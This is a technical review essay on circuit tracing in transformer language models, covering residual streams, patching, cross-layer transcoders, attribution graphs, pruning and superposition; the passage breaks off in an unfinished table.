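# Distributed information in transformer residual streams and the limits of circuit tracing

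## The residual stream, circuits and what it means to miss an influence

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how such a network arrives at its output by studying its internal computation as well as its behaviour. They often look for circuits, small subgraphs of the network that they claim produce a particular behaviour. Circuits are useful because they are small, which requires leaving out most of the network. How much researchers can leave out without losing something important depends on how information travels inside a transformer.

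### The residual stream as a running sum

The network keeps one vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. In small models the list has hundreds of entries, in large ones up to tens of thousands. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network). Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. If $x_l$ is the vector after $l$ layers, then

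$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}(x_l) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(x_l + \mathrm{Attn}(x_l)\big)$$

where the attention term also depends on the vectors at earlier positions. No term overwrites $x_l$. Follow the equation back to the start and the vector at any depth turns out to be the embedding plus the output of every block so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer a matrix, the unembedding, converts it into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities.

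An MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a set of numbers called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's size.

Attention is the part that moves information from one position to another. An attention block consists of several heads, and at position $i$ each head computes

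$$\mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The QK part of a head computes $A_{ij}$, which sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The matrix $W_Q$ turns $x_i$ into a query, $W_K$ turns $x_j$ into a key, and a softmax turns the dot products of queries and keys into positive weights that sum to one. The OV part, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what the head copies. In "The keys on the cabinet", a head at "cabinet" could put most of its weight on "keys" (QK) and copy the information that the subject is plural (OV). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the two parts separate cleanly in the algebra. They also showed that, although most code stacks the outputs of a block's heads before a single multiplication, the result is the same as if each head independently added its own output to the stream.

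The equations above leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block reads it. Elhage and colleagues also leave it out, because one can merge it into the neighbouring weights up to a scaling factor. That factor depends on the whole vector, so each contribution slightly changes the scaling of all the others. But normalisation acts on each position separately and adds no new route for influence.

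### A direct connection between any two components

Since the stream is a sum, to read it is to read every earlier output at once. Suppose a late component reads through a matrix $W_I$, and each earlier component $j$ has added $W_O^j r_j$, where $r_j$ is its internal result. Then

$$W_I x = W_I x_0 + \sum_j W_I W_O^j\, r_j$$

and every earlier component has a term of its own. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_I W_O^j$ a virtual weight. It appears nowhere in the stored model, but the effect is the same as if a set of weights ran straight from one component to the other, whether there are forty layers between them or none. The product can be close to zero. A head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger space, and two heads can easily use subspaces that do not overlap. Still, whatever a component has written stays in the stream until another component cancels it by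 writing the negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do exactly that.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that was for a long time the one circuit researchers used most, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A head's output is available to all heads in later layers. It is also available to the MLP in its own layer, because attention comes before the MLP.

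| From | To | Pairs of layers | Connections per pair | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Head | 66 | 144 | 9,504 |
| Head | MLP | 78 | 12 | 936 |
| MLP | Head | 66 | 12 | 792 |
| MLP | MLP | 66 | 1 | 66 |

That makes 11,298 connections. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives 32,491 edges for the same model because it counts them differently. It counts a head's query, key and value inputs separately, which turns the 10,296 connections that end in a head into 30,888, and it includes another 601 edges that start at the embedding or end at the output.

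Connections are few enough to manage, unlike the routes from the embedding to the output. At each layer, a route can bypass the attention block or go through any one of twelve heads, and then bypass the MLP or go through it. That gives 26 options per layer, and $26^{12}$, or nearly $10^{17}$, routes over twelve layers. Nobody could read an explanation that listed every route, so an explanation has to select some of them.

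### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers describe what a vector represents in terms of features, which are smaller units than heads and MLP blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a feature broadly as a geometric structure in the space of activations (the numbers the network computes on a given input) that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. In practice a feature is nearly always a direction $\phi$, and the projection $\phi^\top x$ measures how strongly it is present. Single neurons make poor features because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a dictionary, a large set of directions of which only a few are active at a time, to approximate the activations. Dictionaries usually have more entries than the stream has dimensions, consistent with the hypothesis that models store features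 in superposition, along slightly overlapping directions.

The nodes of a circuit can be components or features. Researchers studying components usually look for the ones a model needs across a set of prompts of one kind. Those studying features more often draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, whose edges give the linear effect of one feature on another.

Testing whether a node matters requires intervening on it. Ablation removes the node's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Setting it to zero is cruder, because this can put the model in a state that no real text would produce and so break the model even when the node is unimportant. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with one from another prompt. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the cabinet" by "is". A researcher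 runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations from the second. The researcher then reruns the first prompt with one activation swapped for its stored counterpart, and measures how far the preference for "are" over "is" drops.

When patching uses such close pairs, whatever the two prompts have in common (that the text is English, that a verb comes next) can produce nearly the same activations in both runs, so swapping them changes almost nothing. A component that carries this shared information can therefore score near zero even if it is indispensable.

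Hanna and colleagues use the same swap to test a finished circuit. Let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. The input to each node $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{u} \big( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1-i_{uv})\, z'_u \big)$$

with $i_{uv}=1$ for edges inside the circuit and 0 for the rest. If the whole model scores $b$ on the clean prompts and $b'$ on the corrupted ones, a circuit that scores $m$ has a faithfulness of $(m-b')/(b-b')$. Their target was at least 85% with 1–2% of the edges. *MechRL* (2026) compares the full output distributions rather than one chosen score, and normalises the result in the same spirit, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an empty circuit.

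### Four senses of "distributed"

People who doubt that circuits can be complete often say that information in a transformer is distributed. "Distributed" can mean at least four different things, and we can illustrate each with the fact that the subject of a sentence is plural.

Plurality may be distributed over, say, thirty directions, each with other uses as well, instead of having a single direction of its own. Being spread over many coordinates of the vector would matter little by itself, because the stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

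An influence may be distributed over components, as when a dozen heads each add a little along the same direction. It may be distributed over layers, with one contribution at layer 3 and corrections at layers 8 and 11, so that the residual stream at layer 5 includes the first contribution but not the corrections. Or it may be distributed over token positions, partly at "keys" and partly at "cabinet" in a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet", until a later head combines the parts.

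Information can be spread across many directions without being spread across many components, and vice versa. One head can write along thirty directions in a single step, and twelve heads in one layer can all write along the same direction. A better dictionary might deal with the thirty directions, but it wouldn't help with the twelve heads. Finding a compact representation also doesn't rule out a spread-out one. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a single direction in the stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other layers and components that nobody has yet identified.

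### No hidden routes in the full computation

Information still has no hidden route through a transformer. Within one forward pass (one run of the network over a text), each component takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output to it, and there is no other path from one layer to the next. MLP blocks and normalisation work on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Any influence of an early word on a late prediction must therefore travel along the stream and through attention heads. If every $i_{uv}$ in the formula above is 1, the "circuit" is the whole model and reproduces its output exactly.

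The restriction to one forward pass matters, though, because a model runs again for each token it writes. Its earlier tokens become part of its input, so the text can carry information from one pass to the next. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-discovery methods explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour spanning many tokens remains hard to analyse.

A simplified graph misses an influence when an intervention on the model changes the output and no interpreted node or edge of the graph accounts for the change. The intervention has to be on the model because the graph can only respond in ways its makers built into it. If a researcher can decode a fact from the activations, but altering it doesn't change anything the model does, the graph can leave that fact out without missing an influence. Researchers may need to alter several components together to see a change, since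 others can take over when only one is gone. The node has to be interpreted because one labelled "everything else" can make the arithmetic come out right without explaining the change.

A circuit can have a high faithfulness score and still fail this test. If it omits one head that raises the score by 0.3 and another that lowers it by 0.3, it scores as well as the whole model but has missed two influences. Hanna and colleagues therefore separate faithfulness from completeness. On a task about categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), one of their approximate methods found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while circuits built from real patching scores did worse. They suggest that the better-scoring circuit may have left out heads that work against the right answer.

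Such heads do exist. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) tested an algorithm called ACDC, which works through the graph from output to input and deletes an edge if removing it increases the divergence from the full model by less than a threshold $\tau$. For a task in which GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On another task, in which the model must work out which of two people receives an object, earlier work had identified heads that make the correct name less likely. ACDC missed these heads when it optimised the difference between the two names' logits. It recovered them when it used the divergence between whole output distributions, but only with very small thresholds.

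The deletion rule caps the error added by each deletion at $\tau$ but sets no useful limit on the total, which could in principle approach $30{,}000\,\tau$ after 30,000 deletions. Many contributions that are each too small to keep may add up to a large one, and one can detect this only by testing the finished circuit.

### Imperfect tools and limited forms

Some of these losses come from the tool, and a better search or more computing time would recover the missing influence without changing the kind of graph. Edge attribution patching, for example, estimates the effect of every swap from the gradient at the clean prompt instead of running the model once per edge. If the gradient is flat there, an edge scores near zero even if swapping it would change the output a good deal. On subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues found that this method's circuits were completely unfaithful until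 it could keep 1,000 edges. Averaging the gradient over five points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one fixed this, in part because the edge from the embedding to the first MLP then got an appropriately high score.

Other losses come from the form of the explanation, and no search method can fix them. If the nodes are whole MLP blocks, then "MLP 5" is the same node whether the block is adding numbers or recalling a fact, and the graph doesn't show the difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give some idea of how much this matters. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using first components and then single MLP neurons as nodes. With one discovery method, a median of 89% of the components in the circuit for a given prompt also appeared in at least half of the circuits for other prompts of the same task.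 But removing a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Removing a task's own neuron circuit did far more damage than removing another task's, but only about 4% of the neurons in a prompt's circuit recurred that often.

I don't think form explains all of that. A second discovery method gave a gap of 5.4 points instead of 0.7. For the same task, the component circuits from the two methods had an overlap of 0.23 (where 1 means identical), less than the 0.56 between the circuits that the first method found for two different tasks. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did, so we cannot yet say how much of the loss a better method would recover.

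## How an attribution graph is built and what it drops

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave attribution graphs their current form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They tried the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model from October 2024. Building a graph takes several steps, and most of them can leave out an influence, either because the step is an approximation or because the graph's definition excludes that influence.

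### The cross-layer transcoder

MLP blocks are the main obstacle to tracing one feature's effect on another, because their nonlinearity makes it hard to tell how much each input contributed to an output. A transcoder is a dictionary that avoids this problem by using a block's input to predict its output through a small number of active features.

An ordinary, per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP block. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

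$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\big)$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The prediction of the MLP output $y^\ell$ adds up contributions from features at this layer and at every earlier one:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

So each feature has one encoder vector, the direction it reads, and a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

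$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

The first term penalises bad predictions and the second penalises feature activity. In the second, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a feature never exceeds $\lambda$, however active it is or however many layers it writes to, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Seven features that each do the same job at one layer can add up to $7\lambda$ to the loss, while one feature that does the job at all seven layers adds at most $\lambda$, so training favours the single feature if it predicts the outputs equally well.

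The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active. Their normalised reconstruction errors were about 11.5% and 21.7%, respectively.

### From a replacement model to an exact match

Substituting $\hat y^\ell$ for $y^\ell$ at every layer gives a replacement model, in which attention still runs as usual. Each prediction error slightly changes the stream that the next features read, and the CLT was not trained on such altered streams. For the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made these prompts fairly hard by choosing random passages where the original model predicts the right token with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders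 Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier stayed close to its normal performance when only its late MLPs were replaced, but got worse when all layers were replaced at all positions.

A match on half the prompts isn't enough to explain a particular output. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and hold fixed its attention patterns, the denominators of its normalisation steps, and the errors $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$ at every layer and position. Adding the errors back gives

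$$\hat y^\ell + e^\ell = y^\ell$$

so every activation and every logit now agrees exactly with the original.

This agreement follows from the subtraction, so it would hold for any dictionary, even one with random features or none at all. With no features, $e^\ell$ would equal $y^\ell$. A better dictionary only reduces how much of the total the error terms supply.

Suppose part of a network computes $x^2$ and its replacement computes $2x$. If $x = 3$ on the prompt, the original gives 9 and the replacement gives 6, so adding an error term of 3 makes them match. If $x$ then rises to 4 and the error stays fixed, as it does in a local replacement model, the original gives 16 and the replacement gives $8 + 3 = 11$. The two match on the prompt but respond differently when $x$ changes.

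Even a dictionary with no reconstruction error could rely on different signals than the original model does. If two signals in the stream always occur together in ordinary text, an MLP block might read one while the CLT feature that imitates it reads the other. Their outputs would be identical until a researcher removed one of the signals. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the degree to which a replacement responds to perturbations as the original does, and they say that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee it.

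### Edges

Once the attention patterns and denominators are fixed, everything between two features is linear. The stream only adds, the attention heads multiply by fixed matrices, and the features have taken the place of the MLP blocks. The edge from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

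Here $J$ is a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a change in the stream at one position and layer affects the stream at another, counting every route through residual connections and the OV parts of heads. The formula takes what $s$ writes at each layer, carries it forward to where $t$ reads, and measures how much of it lies along the direction $t$ reads. If the activation is 4 and the weight is 0.5, the edge is their product, 2. The edges into a feature sum exactly to its value before the JumpReLU threshold.

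The nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the most likely output tokens, and one error node for each layer and position. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since their values are taken as given. The graph also shows what a head moved but not why it attended where it did, because the attention patterns are fixed.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used such graphs to study Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path leads from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, and the output changed to "Sacramento".

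### Influence and the two scores

An edge gives only a direct effect. To rank nodes by their effect along all paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale so that the edges into every node sum to 1. If $A$ is now the resulting matrix, with targets as rows and sources as columns, then $A^2$ contains the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

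$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Edges run only forward through the network, so the series has finitely many nonzero terms. A node's influence on the output is the average of its entries in the logit rows of $B$, weighted by the probability of each candidate token.

Two scores use these quantities to measure how much of the influence passes through features instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt instead of to an error node. If a logit gets 70% of its input from one feature and 30% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% from the prompt and 20% from another error node, the replacement score is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes (70% for the logit and 80% for the feature), giving more weight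 to nodes with more influence on the output.

For one example prompt, about telephone interviews at the US patent office, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the CLT graph, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for the graph from per-layer transcoders. CLT graphs also scored higher on average over a larger set of prompts.

The two graphs have almost the same completeness, but their replacement scores differ widely. For another example prompt, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Losing about a fifth at every step leaves $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT graph and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the per-layer graph, close to the actual scores. This calculation is rough because it mixes two prompts, but it suggests that the CLT graph scores higher mostly because its paths are shorter,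 and hardly at all because its features explain more of each step.

### How far scores from open models compare

Since 2025, several groups have trained similar dictionaries for open-weight models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, describes replications on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Llama models with about a billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B. Many of the earlier findings carried over. For instance, Gemma-2-2B also activates "Texas" features before features that promote "Austin", although it also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When GPT-2 completed the dates of a war, the graphs differed somewhat from the circuit of heads and MLP blocks that earlier research had found. Many features applied only to a narrow range of years, and one promoted even numbers after an odd year, which does not help with the task.

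*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, gives approximate scores for GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for four CLT variants trained on the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, all tested on the same 100 prompts.

| Source | Model and dictionary | Scored on | Replacement | Completeness | Unexplained variance or error |
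|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, CLT | One example prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 | about 11.5% (over many texts) |
| Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues | GPT-2, per-layer transcoders with skip connections | Curated prompts | 0.72 | not given | 23% |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, CLTs | Both models together | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | 20–30% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, four CLTs | 100 selected prompts | 0.58–0.62 | 0.89–0.90 | 27–32% |

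The small models score higher than the 18-layer model even though their dictionaries leave more unexplained, but this doesn't mean they are better understood. They have fewer layers (GPT-2 has 12 and Qwen3-8B has 36), so there are probably fewer steps at which influence can come from an error node. The prompts also differ. Zhuo and colleagues kept only cases where the model predicts the right token without much confidence, the token is rare, and it doesn't occur earlier in the prompt. Without such a filter, scores can be very different. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time on prompts from the paper's own tasks, compared with 50% for Ameisen and colleagues.

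Comparisons within one study are safer, but even there the measures can disagree. Of the four CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained, the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, because it had 452 active features per token where the best had 360, and more features give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's output distribution closer to the original's. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the graphs accounted for less of the influence even though the replacement model behaved more like the original.

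Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, also gives completeness and replacement scores for subgraphs that users put together, but these measure something different from other scores with the same names. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), they count only the features that someone has placed in a group, so every other feature lowers the score as an error node would.

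### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues sort the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the strongest until these add up to 80% of the total. They then do the same with edges, at 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They chose the thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and making the graph readable. A prompt about an invented acronym shows what the choice costs:

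| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 55 nodes to 236 raises completeness by 0.17, or about 0.001 per extra node, compared with about 0.013 per node for the first 55. The graph has many weak nodes, and the default setting removes most of them.

Published diagrams are smaller still, because researchers group similar features by hand and draw only the groups that seem interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how well these diagrams account for the output. The diagrams often omit features that are necessary but dull, such as those indicating that the prompt is a maths problem.

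### Do small contributions cancel?

The ranking uses absolute values, so it ignores whether a node raises or lowers the output. A constructed example shows what can go wrong. Forty nodes each have 2% of the absolute influence on a logit. Twenty-one of them push it up and nineteen push it down. Another 2,000 nodes have 0.01% each, and all of them push it down. Pruning at 80% keeps exactly the forty strong nodes, whose net effect is

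$$21 \times 2\% - 19 \times 2\% = +4\%$$

The 2,000 weak nodes together contribute −20%, so the full sum is −16%. The pruned graph keeps the required amount of influence but predicts an effect in the wrong direction.

Pruning can mislead even if only a modest majority of the weak nodes push the same way. If 1,200 of them push down and 800 push up, the tail contributes −4% and cancels the visible effect. But if each weak node were equally likely to push either way, independently of the others, the tail's total would typically be only about half a percentage point, and pruning would do little harm. The harm in a real graph therefore depends on whether its tail leans to one side.

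Ameisen and colleagues' ablation tests don't settle this, because they remove one feature at a time. The unpruned graph is more informative. Its signed edges into a logit add up exactly to the part of the logit that the graph accounts for, so a researcher could add up the edges that pruning discards. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues do something similar when they score pruned graphs. Whenever they remove a node, they add its signed output to the error node at the same layer and position, and only then take absolute values. With all 2,000 weak nodes of the example at one layer and position, the error would be 20% if they all pushed the same way. If half pushed each way, the error would be zero and the score perfect. Comparing this score with one that adds up absolute values from the start would show how much cancels within each layer and position, although contributions could still cancel across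 layers. To find out whether the sum also holds in the original model, a researcher would have to remove the whole tail from it at once.

Two of Ameisen and colleagues' other observations make me doubt that the signs are random. First, large dictionaries tend to split one concept among many narrower features. When they looked for a feature that promotes "during" on all twelve of their test prompts, they found only features that were active on some of them, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. The features that share a concept should mostly affect the output in the same direction, and the weaker ones can easily fall below the pruning threshold. Second, setting the features of interest to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's output, and they had to set them to negative values instead. I would expect this if features or error nodes outside the selected group were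 producing the same effect. In both cases, the tail would more often add to the visible effect than reverse it. A graph would then tend to understate the effects it shows, which is less serious than getting their sign wrong, but neither observation measures the tail directly.

### Features that are missing because something suppressed them

An attribution graph also leaves out some features before any pruning. An edge is the source feature's activation times a weight, so a feature with an activation of zero has no outgoing edges and never enters the graph, even though its inactivity can determine the output.

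In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that make the model more likely to decline a question, and features for familiar names that suppress them. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the form of a question and −5 from the features for Michael Jordan (the numbers are made up). The total is −2, which JumpReLU sets to zero, so the feature doesn't appear in the graph. The −5 edge doesn't appear either, so the graph doesn't show that the Michael Jordan features prevented a refusal. If a researcher switches them off in the model, the total rises to +3, the "can't answer" feature becomes active, and the model may decline to answer, which the researcher couldn't have predicted from the graph.

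Pruning less of the graph doesn't recover the suppressed feature, because inactive features were never in the graph. The CLT still contains the feature and the weights that suppress it, so a researcher who suspects they matter can add them by hand. It is hard to know what to add, though, because a few hundred features are active on a token and tens of millions are inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when the researcher can guess the right comparison. They also suggest ablating each active feature in turn and noting which inactive features become active. This doesn't require guessing the cause, but it would miss a feature that several others suppress at once, since the remaining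 ones may still keep it inactive.

### Testing the graph against the model

Evidence for mechanistic faithfulness has to come from interventions on the original model, because the exact match shows so little. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn and measured the effect on the features after it. The influence of a source feature on a target, as estimated from the graph, had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.72 with the size of the actual effect.

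The procedure itself produces part of that agreement. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so an ablation has to cover a range of them. Within that range, Ameisen and colleagues hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values and keep the attention patterns fixed. The direct effect on any feature that reads inside the range must therefore almost exactly match the edge's prediction. The test can only fail on indirect effects further along, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third.

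Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test by perturbing the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and comparing how their residual streams changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With every further layer, the directions drifted apart gradually and the sizes diverged badly, more so for larger dictionaries. They suspect that the replacement model's fixed normalisation is the cause. The original model scales larger vectors down more strongly, which restrains a growing change, but the replacement does not. Attention was again fixed in both models, so the test didn't measure any disagreement that changes in attention would cause.

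Yet many of their interventions on particular prompts worked as expected, though these were easier tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features, checked only whether the effects went in the right direction, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. For Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues consider changes in the actual output the most important check, because their method of holding activations fixed cannot guarantee such changes. They also estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published case studies come from that quarter.

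### Chains that become a single feature

CLTs were meant to simplify graphs by merging repeated steps, but the repetition may sometimes be part of the mechanism. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph collapses this path into features at layer 1 that write to all the later layers.

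There is a good reason to collapse a chain of similar features into one node. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks everything in it, so information gradually fades unless it is written again. A chain of Copenhagen features may simply be maintaining one fact, which a single node summarises fairly. But in the per-layer graph the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph omits these interactions. If they also occur in the original model, suppressing Denmark halfway through should weaken Copenhagen in later layers, whereas the CLT graph implies that Copenhagen would be unaffected. Ameisen and colleagues don't claim that the loop exists in the original model. They observed it in a different replacement model, which has its own reconstruction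 errors.

The sparsity penalty favors such merging whether or not it reflects the model, because one feature incurs a smaller penalty than seven. Merging also shortens paths, which raises the replacement score, so the score can rise without any gain in faithfulness. Measurements by Ameisen and colleagues are consistent with this. CLTs had much better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, but the two were about equally faithful in the direction of their responses to perturbation. The per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer later, though their errors then accumulated slightly faster.

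Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base with the number of active features fixed at 360 per token and their division among the 36 layers learned during training. Layer 3 averaged 13.8 active features and the last layer only 0.9. The last MLP block reads the residual stream at its own layer, but the CLT often has to reconstruct that block's output from features that read the stream much earlier. Zhuo and colleagues credit Lange and others with observing that early features can write to every later layer with little added penalty.

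### Comparing slopes

A more direct way to check a transcoder is to compare its slopes with those of the MLP block it imitates, as in the example of $x^2$ and $2x$. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) does this using Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output changes with each input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3.

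Nearly all of that came from features that closely copy a single neuron of the original block, in both what they read and write. These features alone matched the block as well as the whole transcoder did, while the others reached about 0.05. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, most of the features found in both were again copies of neurons. Researchers adopted transcoders because individual neurons are hard to interpret, but here the transcoder followed the original computation best where it copied a neuron.

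Many of the features that aren't copies are still useful because they correspond to recognisable concepts that no single neuron represents cleanly, including particular two-word phrases. A low Jacobian score also concerns only very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test larger interventions in this comparison. Their main results are for per-layer transcoders, but they also report that in two open CLTs, features that write more to later layers resemble neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections don't follow the original model's computation. The evidence is indirect because a feature could be faithful without resembling any one neuron.

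*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible remedy called Jacobian matching, which adds a training penalty when the transcoder's slopes differ from the original's. In the example above, $2x$ would be penalized as a replacement for $x^2$ at $x = 3$ because its slope there is 2 instead of 6. But the penalty would apply only at the training inputs, so a larger intervention could still move the two models to points where their slopes differ.

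## Superposition: many features in one vector, and the interference between them

Attribution graphs contain thousands of weak edges that pruning removes, and superposition is one reason to expect so many. If a model stores more features than its residual stream has dimensions, their directions have to overlap. Almost every active feature then slightly changes the value read for almost every other, an effect called interference. Its importance for circuit tracing depends on how much of it gets past the model's nonlinearities and whether the combined effect of what remains is significant.

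### Why sparse features can share dimensions

A space with $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ directions at right angles to each other, so a network with more features than that must either drop some or let their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied this choice in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using a network small enough to understand completely. It squeezes $n$ feature values $x$ into a vector $h$ with only $d$ entries and then tries to recover them:

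$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^\top h + b\big)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, $b$ is a list of learned biases, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the average of

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Each feature is nonzero with probability $p$, in which case its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Features with a small $p$ are sparse.

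A network with a single dimension for two equally important features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, can store one feature or both. If it gives the dimension to $x_1$ and always guesses the average for $x_2$, the loss is the variance of $x_2$, which is $p/3 - p^2/4$. Alternatively, it can store $h = x_1 - x_2$ and read $x_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $x_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Both readings are exact when only one feature is nonzero. When both are nonzero, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. The average loss over all inputs is then $p^2/3$.

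| Probability that a feature is nonzero | Loss if one feature is dropped | Loss if both share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
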